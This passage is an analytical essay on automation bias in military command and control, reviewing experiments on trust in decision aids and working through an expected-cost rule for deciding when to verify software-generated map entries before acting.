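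Software can project a track along its current course, but it can't use information that nobody has entered. Cummings and Guerlain describe this limit in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, which covers their plans for software to redirect Tomahawk missiles in flight. In a strike with up to 128 missiles, they wanted software to find those with enough fuel and the right warhead, because the search would overwhelm a person. But choosing among those missiles could depend on what the operator knew. For example, an operator who knew that an intelligence agency expected another target to appear soon would want to keep a suitable missile for it.

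Cummings and Guerlain then tested paper mock-ups on 64 undergraduates, who had about an hour and a half of training. One version showed only the data, and the other also highlighted suggested solutions. The suggestions didn't reliably improve performance and raised the risk of automation bias, so the researchers kept automation of the final choice to a minimum. Students using paper charts differ greatly from missile controllers at sea, but the result is a good reason to test a recommendation before assuming it helps.

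A headquarters could check its own understanding by freezing an exercise, blanking the screens and asking its officers questions, a method Endsley uses in simulations. An officer who can say where the fuel trucks were, but not why they matter or where the tanks will go, has only the first level of situation awareness.

### A map that is ten seconds late

People can misperceive a situation even when the map is only slightly out of date. Bryant and Smith tested this for Canada's defence research agency in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (2011). In their first experiment, 24 civilian volunteers guarded a checkpoint in a modified video game and had to shoot enemies but not friends. Each volunteer played with no aid, with a device on the rifle that lit up when aimed at a friend, and with a hand-held map that showed friends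 as blue dots. Both aids increased the share of enemies shot and reduced the share of friends shot, and neither was clearly better than the other.

In a second experiment with 24 volunteers, everyone had the map, but in two of the four rounds its dots were ten seconds late. The volunteers still shot more than 90 percent of the enemies, but they shot significantly more friends than when the map was current. Telling them about the delay before one of the delayed rounds made no measurable difference.

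The round with the warning always came after the one without it, so people may have kept habits from the earlier round. The experiment was also small enough that it could miss a modest benefit. The game was simple, showing one figure at a time, and players couldn't shout a challenge as a real soldier could. Bryant and Smith want tests in more realistic conditions.

Still, the result makes sense. A soldier walking at 1.5 metres per second is 15 metres from his dot after ten seconds. A user who knows about the delay knows the dot is wrong, but not where the soldier is now. If that user reads "no dot here" as "no friend here", the soldier is in danger. A 15-metre circle around each dot might work better than a warning because it would show where the soldier could be.

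### Telling people how reliable the aid is

Soldiers can also use aids that work like an aircraft's IFF, and an "unknown" from one of these is much weaker evidence than a "friend". In 2009 Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands found that people who were told how reliable the "unknown" answer was relied on it more appropriately than people who had to work it out for themselves. Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* reports that in Jamieson's work, automatic target detection helped soldiers shoot better, especially when they knew how far to trust it.

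Soldiers can find it hard to learn an aid's reliability from experience alone. An aid that is right 80 percent of the time has about a 12 percent chance of getting six or fewer of its first ten answers right. In combat, soldiers may never find out whether an answer was right.

An average reliability figure can also mislead when reliability changes during a mission. In 2006, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested this with thirty instructor pilots, who flew a simulator with an aid that advised them about ice on the aircraft. Some pilots knew only the aid's overall accuracy, while others saw its confidence change as they flew. The pilots with the live display had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse an action when the aid had been wrong. In other experiments, some people failed to rely on a good aid even when it displayed likelihoods. Still, the pilots' result suggests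 that a map should show the sensor's current reliability rather than its reliability when the army bought it.

### Nine countries and a class of cadets

In the largest experiment on aircraft identification, Horowitz and Kahn (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023; journal version 2024) surveyed about 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's from the shape of its wings and tail. Most then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and could change their answer.

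They did so 23 percent of the time. How readily they followed the AI depended on how much they knew about AI and how often they had used it. The modelled rate was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for people with some, and 16 percent for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with a little knowledge are the most likely to over-rely on AI.

That may be right, but changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. The researchers made each recommendation right or wrong at random, and participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice questions, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice that is right half the time. People with more AI background may also differ from the others in ways the survey didn't measure.

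In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. On the easier questions, where everyone could see enough to check the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0 percent for the survey participants. The researchers used a model to estimate the rates for only those trials in which the AI was wrong, and found 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the survey participants.

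The cadets were much better at the practice questions, getting 77 percent right while the public got 52 percent. A gap remains after the model adjusts for this, so skill probably doesn't explain all of it. But the experiment can't separate the effect of what West Point teaches from the kind of person who goes there, and the two groups took the test about three years apart.

Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as "extensively tested" (8.5 percent against 4.6 percent). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good calibration. The cadets responded sensibly to what they were told, but the tested adviser was wrong just as often as the untested one. If a manufacturer exaggerates its testing, the exaggeration will most mislead officers who take such statements seriously.

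The finding on under-reliance is weaker. The paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice. If the advice was correct in half of the cadets' 516 trials, and their first answers were right as often as during practice, about 200 of the 229 supposed rejections were agreement. That leaves about 30 real rejections in about 60 trials where the cadet needed correcting. This estimate is rough because the cadets' first answers were probably worse under time pressure than during practice.

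The experiment is weak evidence of how a brigade commander would act at night while monitoring three radios. The cadets volunteered for a small course bonus, and their mistakes endangered nobody. They also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a commander usually sees the software's label on the map first, which makes it harder to form an independent opinion. The experiment also couldn't test whether people fail to act when the software gives no alert, because the cadets could change an answer only after receiving advice.

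Kahn also worked on *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. It compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and finds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

### Remedies and the work they add

Showing uncertainty, age and source on the map is the most obvious remedy. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* proposes a way to measure the effect, using a shared map with software-identified targets, and argues that effective displays of uncertainty lead to sounder decisions. The icing experiment supports that view, but the Canadian one shows that people can know data is old and still misuse it. The extra information would also clutter the map, since three facts for each of 200 symbols makes 600 more things to read. A display could show all three facts only when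 an officer selects a symbol as a possible target, and mark the other symbols with a simple sign such as Vezha's orange frames.

Another remedy is to make people think before they accept a label. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 199 people who used AI advice to make meals healthier. Making people decide for themselves first, wait for the advice or ask for it reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to think critically about the advice and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

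For a military map, this could mean that a reviewer has to name the object before seeing the software's label, or type a reason for accepting it. If that adds ten seconds per alert, reviewing 268 alerts takes about 45 minutes longer. Typed reasons also tend to become a formality. Officers who reused old storyboards in their reports would soon find a sentence that the system always accepted, and reuse that too. It seems better to require a reason only for objects that someone wants to attack.

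Unlike a typed reason, independent confirmation adds new evidence, but it also takes up sensor time. If a brigade wants to confirm 20 targets an hour and each takes a drone five minutes, it needs 100 minutes of flying every hour, which leaves two drones little time to search for anything else.

Alarms for degraded sensors would have helped on USS Gettysburg, where the watch didn't know that its IFF was failing. Madison and colleagues list the ability to monitor a system's reliability as a condition for meaningful human control. But if each of 50 sensors raises one false alarm a day, the staff gets one about every half hour and may start to ignore them. An alarm is more useful if it also changes the affected symbols on the map, for example by removing "friendly" and "hostile" labels that depend on the broken sensor, so that officers don't have to remember a message from an hour ago.

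Some experimental evidence supports drills with false tracks. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though not always enough. Similarly, a review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues also cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

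An exercise could add a nonexistent tank to the map, swap two labels and remove a friendly company. It should also include a few strange tracks that turn out to be real, or officers may learn to pass by rejecting anything odd. CSET recommends qualification standards for users' understanding of a system. Such a standard could count both the false tracks an officer accepts and the real ones the officer rejects. Trainers would need to keep their false tracks out of the live map and make sure they had deleted every one afterwards.

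### When a check is worth the delay

None of these remedies is free, so a staff needs a way to decide where to use them. Let p be the chance that an entry is wrong, q the chance that a check catches the error, L the cost of acting on the error and C the cost of the delay. The expected cost of acting at once is:

pL

A check catches some of the errors but always costs time, so the expected cost of checking first is:

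p(1 − q)L + C

Checking is better when its cost is lower, which simplifies to:

pqL > C

Suppose acting on a wrong entry loses 1,000 points, the delay loses 5 and the check is perfect, so q is 1. Checking is then worthwhile whenever p is above 5/1,000, or 0.5 percent, so the commander should act without checking only if entries of this kind are more than 99.5 percent reliable.

If the check catches only half of the errors, the threshold doubles to 1 percent, and the commander can act on an unchecked entry that is 99 percent reliable. The threshold rises because the same delay now catches fewer errors, not because the entry is any safer. A commander with only a poor check available should look for a better one before accepting the higher threshold.

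The p in the formula is the chance that this entry is wrong, which isn't the same as the share of vehicles the software misses. Software that finds 70 percent of enemy vehicles can still produce mostly false alerts over an empty field.

A check can also do harm by rejecting an entry that was right. If it does this with probability r, and each wrong rejection costs M, the rule becomes:

pqL > C + (1 − p)rM

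### A fuel truck and an incoming missile

In Olsen's example, the forecast is that Bravo Company will need fuel in 18 hours. The staff can call the company commander to ask about plans that aren't in the software. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of such a plan, the call reveals it 90 percent of the time, and running out of fuel during an attack is a loss of 200 points. The call is then worth 0.1 × 0.9 × 200, or 18 points. If the tanker needs four hours to get there, the staff has 14 hours to make a five-minute call. They should call, because the delay loses almost nothing, perhaps 1 point for the officers' time.

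For a company in a training area far from the enemy, the chance of an unrecorded plan might be 1 percent. A mistake would only make the tanker a few hours late, so the harm might be 10 points. The same call is then worth 0.09 points, and the staff can send the tanker without calling.

A commander has much less time to check a hostile track. Suppose a cruiser's system labels an approaching object as a missile, and there is a 5 percent chance that it is a friendly jet. Reading its altitude, speed and IFF reply aloud and comparing them with the flight schedule takes ten seconds and would reveal a jet 60 percent of the time. If shooting down a friendly jet counts as a loss of 1,000 points, the check reduces the expected loss by 0.05 × 0.6 × 1,000, or 30 points.

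The expected loss from waiting depends on how far away the object is. Say a missile hitting the ship counts as a loss of 5,000 points. At 60 kilometres, waiting ten seconds might raise the chance of a hit by only 0.1 percentage points, so the expected loss is 0.95 × 0.001 × 5,000, or about 5 points, and the crew should check. At 15 kilometres, the same delay might raise the chance by 2 percentage points, for an expected loss of 95 points, so the crew should fire. The label is just as reliable at 15 kilometres, but the crew no longer has time to question it, which is a strong argument for starting the check when the object first appears.

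If the check leads the crew to mistake one real missile in a hundred for a jet, and they don't correct the mistake in time, this adds 0.95 × 0.01 × 5,000, or about 48 points. That is more than the 30 points the check was worth. The crew therefore needs to use a check that almost never clears a real missile, such as a call answered by a pilot at that position, or to keep tracking the object and stay ready to fire.

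Nobody can do these sums in ten seconds, so a staff would have to do them beforehand and turn them into a few simple instructions. For example, if only software has identified a vehicle within 2 kilometres of a friendly unit, a second sensor must confirm the identification before anyone fires.

### Where the numbers fail

The rule needs a value for p, and a headquarters often doesn't have one. It can estimate p by checking entries and counting the errors. To be 95 percent confident that a kind of entry is more than 99.5 percent reliable, it needs about 600 checks without finding an error, or about 1,000 if its checks catch only 60 percent of errors. The checks also have to come from conditions similar to those in which the headquarters will use the entries, because software that labels objects correctly over open fields in summer may not do so in a snow-covered town.

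The calculation also treats each entry separately, although one fault can affect many. If 20 tracks come from a single radar, and a misalignment would make all of them wrong, one comparison with a friendly aircraft in a known position tests all 20. If acting on each wrong track loses 1,000 points, the possible loss is 20,000, and the check justifies losing 5 points to delay even if the chance of misalignment is only 0.025 percent. A staff that considered the tracks one at a time would wrongly skip the check.

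An enemy can also change p on purpose. If a headquarters never checks a certain kind of entry, the enemy has a good reason to fake that kind, and months of correct entries give no warning of the first fake. It helps to check some entries at random, regardless of the formula's result. If the staff checks one entry in 20 this way and an enemy plants ten false ones, the staff has about a 40 percent chance of checking at least one of them. These checks also help keep the estimate of p up to date.

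The losses are harder still to weigh, because someone has to put a number on the lives of a pilot, a ship's crew or the children in a school. The result can look precise even though it rests on that judgement. The law of war also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, so a commander can't skip a feasible check on a building because the points favour a quick strike.

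### Which entries, and from where

Under this rule, the right level of trust differs between entries on the same map, and it can change for a single entry as conditions change. A staff could write its own version of the following table before an operation.

| Entry | Reasonable to act on when | Check first when |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly vehicle's own position | It is seconds old and satellite navigation is working | Somebody reports jamming or spoofing nearby |
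| Enemy vehicle's location | A laser measured the distance recently | The camera angle was shallow, or the vehicle has had time to move |
| Enemy vehicle's type | Different kinds of sensor agree | Only one video shows it, or the enemy uses decoys |
| Fuel level | The gauge reported within the hour | The company's plans have changed, or its vehicles have been silent |
| Area with no enemy symbols | A suitable sensor searched it recently | The map has no record of a search |

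An officer can check an entry by looking at another screen or calling another headquarters, but this helps only if the other source has different evidence. Suppose a label from a drone has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If the brigade and battalion screens both show that label, the chance is still 10 percent. If a second, independent sensor of the same quality gives the same label, the chance falls to about 1.2 percent, assuming there are only two possible labels and both were equally likely at the start.

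Agreement between screens is persuasive because it usually comes quickly and from people the officer trusts. But a battalion operator who truthfully says "yes, we have it too" may only be confirming that the network works. The officer learns more by asking which sensor saw the object, and when. If both headquarters name the same drone and the same minute, the officer has only one report and still needs a second.
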